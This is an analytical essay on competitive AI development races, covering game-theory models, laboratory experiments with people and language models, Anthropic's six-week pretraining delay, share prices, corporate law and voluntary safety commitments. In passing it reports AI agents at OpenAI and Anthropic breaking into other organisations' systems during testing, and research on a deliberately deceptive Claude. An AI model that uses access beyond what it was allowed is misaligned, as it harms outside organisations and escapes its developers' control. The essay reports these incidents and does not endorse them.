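Each of two companies chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is the total of its past speed, so two units of time at full speed add two units of capability. Safety research and institutions raise a safety threshold at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold, but once it goes above, both companies risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. In the simplest version, the risk has the same rate, λ, however far the company is above the threshold,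 so the chance of disaster in one unit of time spent above it is 1 − e^(−λ).

A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's:

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when both advance equally. Development has no direct cost.

Racing means that both companies always run at speed 1. Pacing means, for two companies that start level on the threshold, that both run at speed *g*. Capability and safety then rise together and the disaster never comes. Either plan is an equilibrium if neither company could gain by departing from it alone. With constant risk, the result depends on two cutoffs:

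- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

A company that races instead of pacing adds capability faster by 1 − *g*. If both race, each company's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), because each gains from its own progress but loses some of that gain to its rival's. If the risk rate λ is below this lower cutoff, both companies are better off racing, and neither would want an agreement to slow down. The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, is the growth that a company with a slight lead gives up if it slows down while its rival races on. In return, it escapes the risk until the rival catches up. If λ is above this cutoff, the leading company is better off slowing down for a while, even if its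 rival never does.

The table gives the cutoffs for slow and fast safety progress when α = 2 and β = 1. The chance of disaster in one unit of time is in brackets.

| Safety speed *g* | Only racing below | Only pacing above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 (39%) | 1.0 (63%) |
| 0.9 | 0.1 (10%) | 0.2 (18%) |

These are illustrations, not estimates of any real company's profits or risks. They do show that faster safety research can make companies more cautious. It reduces the growth they give up by keeping to the threshold, so they will slow down at risks they would otherwise have accepted.

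Between the cutoffs, the companies are in an assurance game spread out over time. If *g* is 0.5, λ is 0.8, and the companies discount future profit at a rate *r* of 3, pacing is worth 1 ÷ (*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 0.40 per unit of current profit, and racing is worth 1 ÷ (*r* − α + β + λ) = 0.36. Both companies prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it alone. In one of the paper's own examples, where the risk grows with the distance above the threshold, a company with a small lead would get 0.3396 by slowing down until its racing rival caught up, and 0.3448 by racing straight away. Racing is worth only 1.5% more, but a company that cares only about profit will still race.

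Fudenberg and Koh find no prisoner's dilemma here, because each company sees the other's progress at once. If one company speeds up, its rival speeds up an instant later, so the first gains almost nothing. The threat of a race can keep both companies slow, provided that they do better by going slowly than by racing.

It also matters when the companies start pacing themselves. If capability is already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and the risk continues in the meantime. With the numbers above, two evenly matched companies following the paper's pacing strategy would accept a pause of up to about 0.1 time units. If safety needed longer, they would race instead. Companies that would have kept to a safe pace from the start may therefore refuse to return to one later.

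### Hidden progress

Developers use their models internally before they release them, so rivals see only old progress. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by keeping each new model hidden for a fixed lag *L*, after which it becomes public and begins to earn money and add risk.

A company can now cheat. It races while its rival paces, and by the time the rival finds out, the cheat has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival then races too, but it can't close the gap, because neither company can go faster than speed 1. The value of cheating is the profit earned before discovery plus the profit earned after it, both reduced for discounting and for the risk of disaster. With α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and *r* = 3, it comes to:

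value of cheating = (1 − e^(−2.3*L*)) ÷ 2.3 + e^(−2.3*L*) ÷ 2.8

The 2.3 is *r* − α + β*g* + λ, which applies while the rival still paces, and the 2.8 is *r* − α + β + λ, which applies once the rival races. The exponent in the last term is also 2.3, because the cheat's lead raises its later profit by a factor of e^(0.5*L*). Honest pacing is worth 0.4. The two values are equal when e^(−2.3*L*) = 0.448, which gives *L* ≈ 0.35.

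So the companies will keep pacing only if each learns of the other's progress within about 0.35 time units, or about 18 weeks if a unit were a year. If secrecy makes the lag longer, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Both companies would still prefer mutual pacing to a race, but each would gain by cheating on a rival that paced.

The longest lag that pacing can survive depends strongly on the risk. The other numbers in this table are unchanged.

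| Risk rate λ | Chance of disaster per time unit | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 45% | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 55% | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.61 |

At λ = 1.0 and above, the companies can sustain pacing whatever the lag, and at 0.5 they can't sustain it even with a short one. Visibility therefore matters most when the companies are only slightly better off pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposed could shorten the lag. The more than 1,300 people who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter want the US government to support work on tools of this kind.

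This version assumes that a hidden model causes no danger until its release, but OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during an internal test. If unreleased models can cause disasters, a company that races in secret takes on some of the risk sooner than the calculation assumes. This makes cheating somewhat less attractive, but it also means that models nobody outside the company has seen may endanger the public.

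*Racing to Ruin*, the earlier paper, also shows limits to visibility. In its model, a company that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If the news travels too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither company ever stops, and the disaster is then certain. If it travels fast enough, both eventually stop, but each would rather stop second and waits for confirmation that the other has stopped first.

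Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company suspects its rival is irrational and will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, the companies may stop at once or race until disaster, and somewhat faster news can do harm because a company loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. The chance that two rational companies race forever becomes small only when trust is high.

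Competition pushes development further even when each company sees everything its rival does. In one of the paper's examples, a company without a serious rival would stop after about 1.9 units of development. Two evenly matched companies could go on to about 3.5, where the risk is nearly twice as high.

### A rival that will not stop

Tan argues that greater danger need not make companies more careful, as it eventually does in all of these games. Suppose a company can release a model worth 30 at a cost of 10. There is an 80% chance that the model is safe and a 20% chance of a disaster that costs every company 100, whoever caused it. The company that releases first takes the whole market. Its expected payoff is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −6. A company that lets its rival go first earns nothing and faces the same risk of disaster, so its expected payoff is −20. Each company therefore releases,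 even though it expects a loss.

If the disaster costs 1,000 instead, the leader expects −186 and the follower −200. Leading is still better by 14 because the disaster lowers both payoffs by the same amount. Tan calls the range of model values in which companies release at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from 12.5 to 37.5 when the disaster costs 100, and from 12.5 to 262.5 when it costs 1,000.

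The argument is valid, but it compares leading only with following. If both companies waited, each would get 0, which is better than −6. Tan deliberately leaves this option out, reasoning that once a race has begun, a company should expect its opponent to accelerate and can't deter it. This is the right-hand column of the payoff tables, where B hurries anyway. There too, any chance of disaster reduces both of A's payoffs in the same proportion, so A hurries however high that chance is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies hold back because their choices affect what the rival does next. Which result applies to OpenAI and Anthropic depends on whether either would respond if the other slowed down.

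Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. If the second company got 40% of the market in the example above, the suicide region would disappear for a disaster that costs 100, though not for one that costs 1,000. Today's market is nowhere near winner-takes-all, since Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in a quarter when it was behind much of the time. But Tan is writing about artificial general intelligence, a future system able to do any intellectual work a person can. Tan expects the first company or country that has it to dominate all the others, and we can't tell from present revenue whether that is right.

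In this model, a company that wants caution may also hurry because it thinks it is more careful than its rival. Say it believes its own release has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. If a disaster costs 100, going first is worth an extra 10 to the company in avoided harm. That covers the cost of release, so the company would go first even if the release earned nothing. This motive grows stronger as the feared disaster gets worse, and if both companies think they are safer than the other, both hurry. Tan interprets the public reasons that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given for competing as examples of this motive.

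In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, Qi (2026) studies a milder race between two companies, in which the first to release gets more than half the market. Both companies release earlier than would be best for society. According to Qi, a minimum safety standard can correct this, but a fixed waiting period makes matters worse. If competition would lead both companies to release in month 10, a mandatory three-month review would lead them to submit their models in month 7. Customers would then get a month-7 model in month 10.

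This would be an important objection to waiting periods, but it doesn't seem to follow from the payoffs Qi sets out. A review of the same length for both companies delays their revenue equally, so it shouldn't change when they want to submit. Qi also assumes that a better model is always a safer one, which leaves out the danger that most frontier testing is meant to detect.

### People and language models in a laboratory race

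Experiments can check whether people behave like the companies in these games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of volunteers play rival companies online, and analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more immediately: 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

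The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it. But a player who won or tied could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The loser of the race did not face this risk. The next table shows what a player could expect from nine rounds if each player stuck to one choice throughout.

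| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10% there is hardly a dilemma, because two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90% the table describes an assurance game, although it doesn't show all the possibilities for players who vary their choices.

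The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People didn't choose Unsafe significantly less often at 90% than at 60%, and a separate test of how much risk they liked to take didn't predict their choices. (The researchers added the 10% version later.)

The clearest other pattern was that players copied their opponents. For a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. One would expect people to behave this way in an assurance game.

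The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment should confirm them before anybody relies on them.

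They also built a mathematical model in which successful strategies spread. At its standard settings, it predicts that people will choose Unsafe 98% of the time when the maximum risk is 60% and 2% of the time when it is 90%. The volunteers showed nothing like that drop. The model fits their choices only if payoffs have very little influence on which strategies spread, so it does little to explain why they chose as they did.

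The experiment makes it more plausible that one company's haste leads another to hurry, but it can't show how strong this effect is between companies with boards, regulators and billions of dollars at stake. The volunteers weren't executives, 44% of them came from South Africa, and only the players could be harmed.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated the game with seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), collecting 60 players' games from each. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the researchers, so this isn't an independent check. The table shows how often the people in the original experiment and six of the models chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

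| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average, but people varied far more among themselves than most of the models did. Claude Sonnet 5, like the volunteers, responded most to the opponent's last move, while two of the Gemini models responded most to the level of risk.

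In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When the researchers added a sentence to its instructions giving it a risk-loving character, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe less often when it was last (50%) than when it was leading (63%).

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues examined this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Its share of Unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third, depending on the story used to present the same game. We can learn something from these results about how language models play the game, but very little about how AI companies behave.

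### How well the assumptions fit

Most of the theory above assumes two companies, but there are about five frontier developers. In the 40% table, A waits if it is at least 60% sure that B will wait. If A had four such rivals, any one of which could cause the disaster and take its customers, it would need to be at least 60% sure that all four would wait. If they decide independently, A would need to be about 88% sure of each one. Qi likewise argues that every additional company makes the race worse, which would put competition policy in conflict with safety.

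In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2022), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues simulated races among 100 or more developers who copy whoever does well. Careless developers move *s* times as fast as careful ones but have a probability *p* of losing everything. When a big prize is close, everyone would do best if all were careful whenever *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but carelessness still spreads if *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*). If careless developers are one and a half times as fast, carelessness spreads at everyone's expense when *p* is between 33% and 78%.

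The range shrank considerably when a few developers had many connections and most had few. Placing the developers on a regular grid, where everyone had the same number of neighbours, made almost no difference. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators might influence a whole industry through a small number of participants. They also found that when the prize is distant and the risk is low, developers can be too careful, and a regulator should encourage them to go faster. However, the developers in their model never change their behaviour in response to a particular rival, so they can't make the kind of conditional promise that supports pacing.

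The assumption that a disaster would ruin all the companies is more doubtful than the assumption about how many companies there are. Fudenberg and Koh count only disasters that end the companies' own profits. An accident that killed many people but left both companies in business would add nothing to λ, and the companies would race as if it couldn't happen. A disaster that ruined only the company responsible would have a different effect, since its rival might profit from it. But managers who care about the public for its own sake would behave as if λ were higher, which would make pacing easier to sustain than the calculation suggests.

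Leaving out the direct cost of development makes racing look better than it is, because a company that slowed down would save some of what it spends on computing. But a company with large computing commitments like Anthropic's must pay them whether or not it slows down, which gives it a reason to keep going that none of the models above includes.

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's game agree on the risk. Suppose instead that A puts the chance of disaster at 40% and B puts it at 10%. B then hurries whatever A does. A would wait if it expected B to wait, but it knows B's estimate, so it hurries too, for an expected payoff of 6 instead of the 3.6 it would get by waiting. If a test raised B's estimate to 40%, both could wait. But a test that missed the danger and lowered A's estimate to 10% would put both companies back in the prisoner's dilemma.

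## Should one company hold back when its rivals do not?

In the payoff tables for companies A and B, a company that expects its rival to hurry earns more by hurrying too. But the tables include only the companies' own earnings, and most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. Waiting alone could therefore be right even if it loses money.

### Whether one company's restraint makes anybody safer

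The simplest argument for holding back alone is moral. A developer shouldn't expose strangers to a serious risk for its own gain, even if its rivals do, just as a driver shouldn't speed through a village even if other drivers do.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the usual argument against holding back alone in February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to stop training models that it couldn't make safe. Futurism quotes him as telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Anthropic went further in its new policy, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage.

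Kaplan is right if the danger depends only on the most careless developer, but not if each developer adds to it. Suppose two companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. If both go ahead, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.75%. If only one does, the chance is 5%, so one company's restraint nearly halves the danger. The payoff tables are based on the opposite assumption, that a second company rushing ahead adds no risk.

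The better assumption depends on the kind of harm. A criminal who wants help with an attack needs only one badly guarded model, so a second makes little difference. But each accident inside a company adds to the total harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems in separate incidents. More care at either company could have spared its own victims, whatever the other did. Kaplan's argument is therefore much stronger for misuse than for accidents in testing or internal use.

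Anyone who argues that restraint does harm must also show that it makes rivals more dangerous, perhaps because they gain customers and money. In the example, the rival's own risk would have to rise from 5% to more than 9.75%. A six-week delay is unlikely to raise it that much, though a company's permanent exit might.

### The Race to the Top

Amodei thinks a careful company can also change how its rivals behave. He uses the phrase "Race to the Top" for this influence, not for a rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. It works mainly through recruitment. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, candidates with several job offers choose Anthropic because of it, and Amodei asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a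 similar effect, and rivals can copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

The man who gave this account has a strong interest in its being true, though the mechanism is plausible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) likes it but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters to recruits.

The mechanism should work best for cheap practices. Anthropic's revenue over the past year was about $6.6 million per employee, according to the prospectus figures that thezvi quotes. Even if every extra recruit brought in that much, a delay that cost $0.93 billion (the estimate above for six weeks) would have to attract about 140 people to pay for itself within a year. That isn't impossible for a company with 5,300 employees, but an extra recruit surely adds far less revenue than the average employee,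 so the delay would have to attract many more. A rival therefore has much less reason to copy a delay than, for example, a published testing method.

The clearest case of one company copying another is embedded evaluators, which OpenAI promised in September to admit, soon after Anthropic made its own promise. Amodei adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the government and leading AI companies, recommended similar steps across the industry. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months before its promise, so it had its own reasons to reassure the public. According to thezvi, the companies have let evaluators in but don't show them everything an employee sees, partly to protect trade secrets. The practice has therefore spread in a weaker form than Anthropic promised. Detailed risk reports have spread less evenly. Thezvi has found useful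 ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, but only occasionally from Google.

Anthropic's 2023 promise to stop training failed as an example to its rivals, at least on Kaplan's account. More than two years later, he explained dropping it by saying that competitors were "blazing ahead". If so, the pressure to hurry moved Anthropic towards its rivals, rather than its promise moving them towards Anthropic. A handful of cases can't settle the matter, but they fit the expectation that practices spread by example more easily when they don't slow a company down than when they do.

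### The argument for staying at the frontier

Anthropic has long held that a cautious company must build some of the most capable models, because otherwise nobody will listen to it and it won't be able to study the real dangers. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported this view in 2023, when the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was planning to make a deliberately deceptive version of Claude to test whether ordinary safety training would remove the deception. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* finds the same idea in Anthropic's 2026 prospectus and calls it a paradox, because more powerful AI is also more likely to behave dangerously.

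Some safety research needs very capable models, but researchers don't always have to work for the companies that train those models. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute both test models that other organizations built. But they depend on the developers for access and can't decide how a developer trains its next model.

The frontier argument depends largely on comparing the cautious company with whoever would replace it. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), illustrates it with rough numbers: an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic develops very advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic also has a 50% chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. If it quits, the chance drops to 60%, so on these numbers it should not stop alone.

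Thezvi objects that leading the race also speeds it up. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In the example, Anthropic's presence raises the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points, but a faster race would outweigh that gain if it lowered everyone's chances by more than 10 points. If the 80% and 60% became 68% and 48%, the overall chance would be 58%, and Anthropic should have stayed out. The frontier argument therefore depends on how much one company's progress speeds up the others, which nobody has measured.

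Amodei also accepts that a company can push its rivals to raise their safety standards without leading, though less strongly. Thezvi takes this as a reason not to lead, especially because he thinks the standards Anthropic calls the top are still badly inadequate. A company could let rivals release the most capable models first and follow a few weeks later. It would add less to the pressure on everyone else, and it would still attract researchers and earn money. Anthropic's revenue, for example, grew by almost half in a quarter when it was often behind.

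Another objection is that companies can use the frontier argument to justify any speed. Every company can believe that it is safer than its rivals and must therefore beat them, as in Tan's model. Supporters of the argument also tend to compare racing with quitting, which makes almost any speed look good. A short delay can be better than racing, even on the argument's own terms. Suppose that Anthropic's AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic comes first, compared with 60% for a rival's. If six weeks of extra safety work raises Anthropic's 80% to 83% but lowers its chance of coming first from 50% to 45%, the overall chance of a good outcome rises from 70% to 70.35%. In this example, the delay is worthwhile if it improves the odds for Anthropic's own AI by more than about 2.2 points. Someone who accepts the frontier argument can therefore still favour delays that really make the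 company's models safer.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find this out. A company can partly deal with this problem by writing down in advance what would make it stop. Anthropic's old policy did so. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus chose the mast because he knew he would judge badly once he heard the Sirens, and a company deciding whether to stop while its rivals are catching up is in much the same position.

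### Spending a lead

A company that is ahead can wait until its rivals have nearly caught up and still keep its lead. Amodei calls his company's six-week postponement of pretraining "very substantial", because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would usually use up a larger share of a lead over an American rival than of a lead over a Chinese one.

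| Lead over the nearest rival | Weeks | Share used by a six-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| Median lead at the frontier (Epoch AI) | 7 | 86% |
| Three months over an American rival | 13 | 46% |
| Six months over a Chinese rival | 26 | 23% |
| Twelve months over a Chinese rival | 52 | 12% |

On these figures, competition from China is a poor reason to refuse a single short delay, though competition from American rivals may be a good one. Repeated delays are harder to justify this way. A company with a typical seven-week lead can wait six weeks once and stay ahead, but a second six-week wait would leave it about five weeks behind. A company that is already behind would fall further back with even one delay.

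A company loses less of its lead by delaying a release if its rivals are slowing down too. RogerDearnaley points out that OpenAI had to slow down by about as much in the autumn because of its own safety problems, so Anthropic may have lost little ground. If so, Anthropic's delay was less of a sacrifice than the table suggests, but it also shows that a company can sometimes wait without losing much, even when there is no agreement, if it picks the right moment.

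As development speeds up, each week of delay puts off more new capability. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. If so, a six-week delay now puts off as much as a twelve-week delay would have at the earlier pace. Safety researchers still gain only six weeks, unless AI has sped up their work too.

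### Money, staff and accidents

Anthropic's policy of February 2026 also claimed that responsible developers who paused would lose the ability to do safety research. That research requires money for computers and salaries, and more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A company that stopped releasing models wouldn't necessarily lose 80% of its revenue, since many customers switch to a new Claude model just because it is available. But its models would become increasingly outdated while it still had to pay for computers and staff.

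Anthropic has committed roughly $500 billion to chips and data centres, with some of the commitments running for ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Spread evenly over ten years, that is $50 billion a year. After its share sale, Anthropic had about $228 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. That would cover these commitments for about four and a half years with no revenue, before salaries and other costs. Anthropic can't go without revenue indefinitely, but it could pay its safety researchers through a delay of six weeks, or even six months.

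Safety researchers would not necessarily leave a company that slows down. If Amodei is right that many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, a delay should help to keep them. A delay can also free people for safety work, and RogerDearnaley reads Amodei's essay as saying that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Staff who want to build the most capable models, however, might well leave for a faster company.

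Caution may also pay for itself by preventing accidents that would drive customers away. Anthropic's revenue run rate was $81 billion in October. If an accident drove away customers who provide a fifth of that revenue, losing them for a year would cost $16.2 billion. A delay costing $0.93 billion would have to reduce the chance of such an accident by 5.7 percentage points to pay for itself. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German market report, gives the company's stock-market value as about $1.42 trillion. If the accident instead halved that value, a reduction of 0.13 points would be enough.

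The accidents so far don't seem to have been of either kind. Anthropic's shares sold for more than planned even though its prospectus disclosed the break-ins, and thezvi attributed the company's slower third-quarter growth to other causes. Self-interest is therefore a good reason to prevent a ruinous accident but a weak reason to prevent smaller ones. This fits the earlier finding that the developer bears only part of the damage.

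### What shareholders can demand

Directors of an ordinary company can usually postpone a product if they reasonably think the delay serves the company in the long run. This weakens a common objection to acting alone, that directors owe their shareholders a profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have even more freedom because both are public benefit corporations.

Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. For Anthropic, that benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Directors satisfy their duty to shareholders if their balancing decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and one that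 at least some people of sound judgment would approve. A six-week delay to improve security would almost certainly meet that standard.

The law allows a company to hold back but gives the public no way to require it. Under these provisions, directors owe no duty to the people who might benefit from the company's mission or be harmed by its conduct. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance competing interests. The company must report on its progress towards the public benefit at least every two years, but its board chooses the standards for measuring it.

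Anthropic's listing on November 19 greatly reduced the stake that shareholders need to sue. In an unlisted company, they must hold at least 2% of the shares. In a listed one, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. At a value of $1.42 trillion, 2% of Anthropic would be $28.4 billion, while $2 million buys about 18,800 shares at the closing price of November 30. Many more investors can now sue, and they could claim that the company was too cautious or not cautious enough. But the directors have the same legal protection as before, so most such suits would probably fail.

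Public shareholders can't outvote the founders either. The Los Angeles Times reports that a single special share, which the seven co-founders control jointly, carries 50.1% of the votes however many ordinary shares the company sells. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the results, is supposed to keep the company to its mission. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors and the shareholders, including the founders, elect another three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control.

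Ordinary shareholders can't stop the founders from slowing down or speeding up. The trust might stop them from speeding up, but Thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule it.

Investors without a majority can still put pressure on the company. A low share price makes it more expensive to raise money and leaves employees' shares worth less, which matters in a business that competes hard for staff. Axios suggested in June that Anthropic's legal status might lead some investors to value it less. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

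### The share price on November 30

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45, on the day it announced the delay to its pretraining. That was only the stock's seventh day of trading, and its price was swinging widely, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. If investors did like the delay, restraint may cost a company less than its opponents claim. The figures below come mostly from *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), another German report.

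| Date | Share price |
|---|---|
| November 19 | $83 issue price, $111.50 first trade |
| November 25 | $73.85 at its lowest |
| November 27 | $91.88 at the close |
| November 30 | $106.45 at the close |
| December 3 | $121.04 at the close |

The price had already risen about 11% on November 27, before the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). It rose another 8.3% on December 3. If a stock can move around 10% in a day for other reasons, a 2% or 3% fall caused by a delay would be undetectable.

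Investors had other reasons to buy on November 30. Anthropic joined a set of MSCI's global share indexes at the close that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the stock. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* mentions rumours of strong November revenue and reports of a coming announcement about encryption. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, an automated summary, counted the delay as bad news, so the shares may have risen in spite of it. The rise added about $190 billion to Anthropic's value, some 200 times the estimated direct cost of a six-week delay, which also suggests that most of the rise had little to do with the delay.

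A better test would look at many delays and compare how the delaying company's shares and its rivals' shares moved at the time. So far, only one such delay has happened at a listed company that specializes in frontier AI, and OpenAI, the closest comparison, isn't listed. Even a reliable result would show only how a delay affects shareholders.

### A delay as a warning

A company's warning that AI is dangerous is easier to believe if the company gives up money because of the danger. Suppose a company that sincerely fears a disaster would pay up to $5 billion to make governments take it seriously, while one that only wants good publicity would pay up to $0.5 billion. Only the sincere company would announce a delay that costs $0.93 billion, so the announcement would be evidence of its sincerity. Both would announce a delay that costs $0.1 billion, so the public couldn't tell them apart. If investors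 reward delays, a delay costs a company little or nothing overall and is a much weaker sign of sincerity.

It is hard for outsiders to judge even how much Anthropic lost by delaying. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asks whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would use the computers for later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replies that an insider would probably expose such a blatant pretence. Evaluators with access to the company's records could check this more reliably.

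UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones, much less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends, and attributes the difference to competition and investor pressure. Anthropic can consistently accept a longer wait under a common rule than it would alone, but the 14 days roughly indicate how much delay it is willing to accept by itself, between a sixth and a quarter of what it asks of everyone.

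Rivals also learn little from the delay about what there is to fear. Amodei wrote that it wasn't a response to any incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred. Rivals can see that Anthropic wants better security and alignment, but the announcement doesn't help them look for a particular fault in their own models. A detailed account of a failed test would help them more, and Anthropic could publish one without delaying anything.

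## Have companies kept their voluntary commitments?

Whether a company publishes a failed test or holds back a model has so far depended mostly on its own promises. A company can let the public down without breaking a promise, either by rewriting it before having to act on it or by promising so little that keeping it changes nothing. Critics often call both of these broken promises, but a fine for breaking a promise wouldn't stop a company from rewriting one or making an empty one.

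### What the companies promised

The Biden administration obtained the first large set of promises in July 2023 from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments, among them "internal and external red-teaming", protection against theft of unreleased models, and public reports on what each major new model can and can't do. The introduction says companies have a duty to make products safe before release, but it describes this duty as testing them and publishing the results. The document doesn't require a company to withhold a model that does badly in testing.

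The commitments also exclude some new models. The July text applies only to models more powerful than the current industry frontier. If the best model on the market scores 80 on some measure, and a company whose own best scores 60 releases one that scores 70, the July text would not commit the company to red-team that model or report on it. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), would cover this release because it compares a new model with the company's own best. But neither version covers a model weaker than one the company already sells, however widely people use it.

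In May 2024, sixteen companies made a stronger promise at a summit in Seoul. Each would publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk before the next summit, in France in early 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, commits them "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep risks below the thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model exceeds them.

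The Seoul text also allows companies to change their approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", provided that they explain the changes publicly. The promise not to deploy is in paragraph IV, so on a literal reading, a company could drop it, publish its reasons, and still be keeping to the Seoul commitments. One could argue that only the methods may change and not the goal, but the text doesn't clearly say so.

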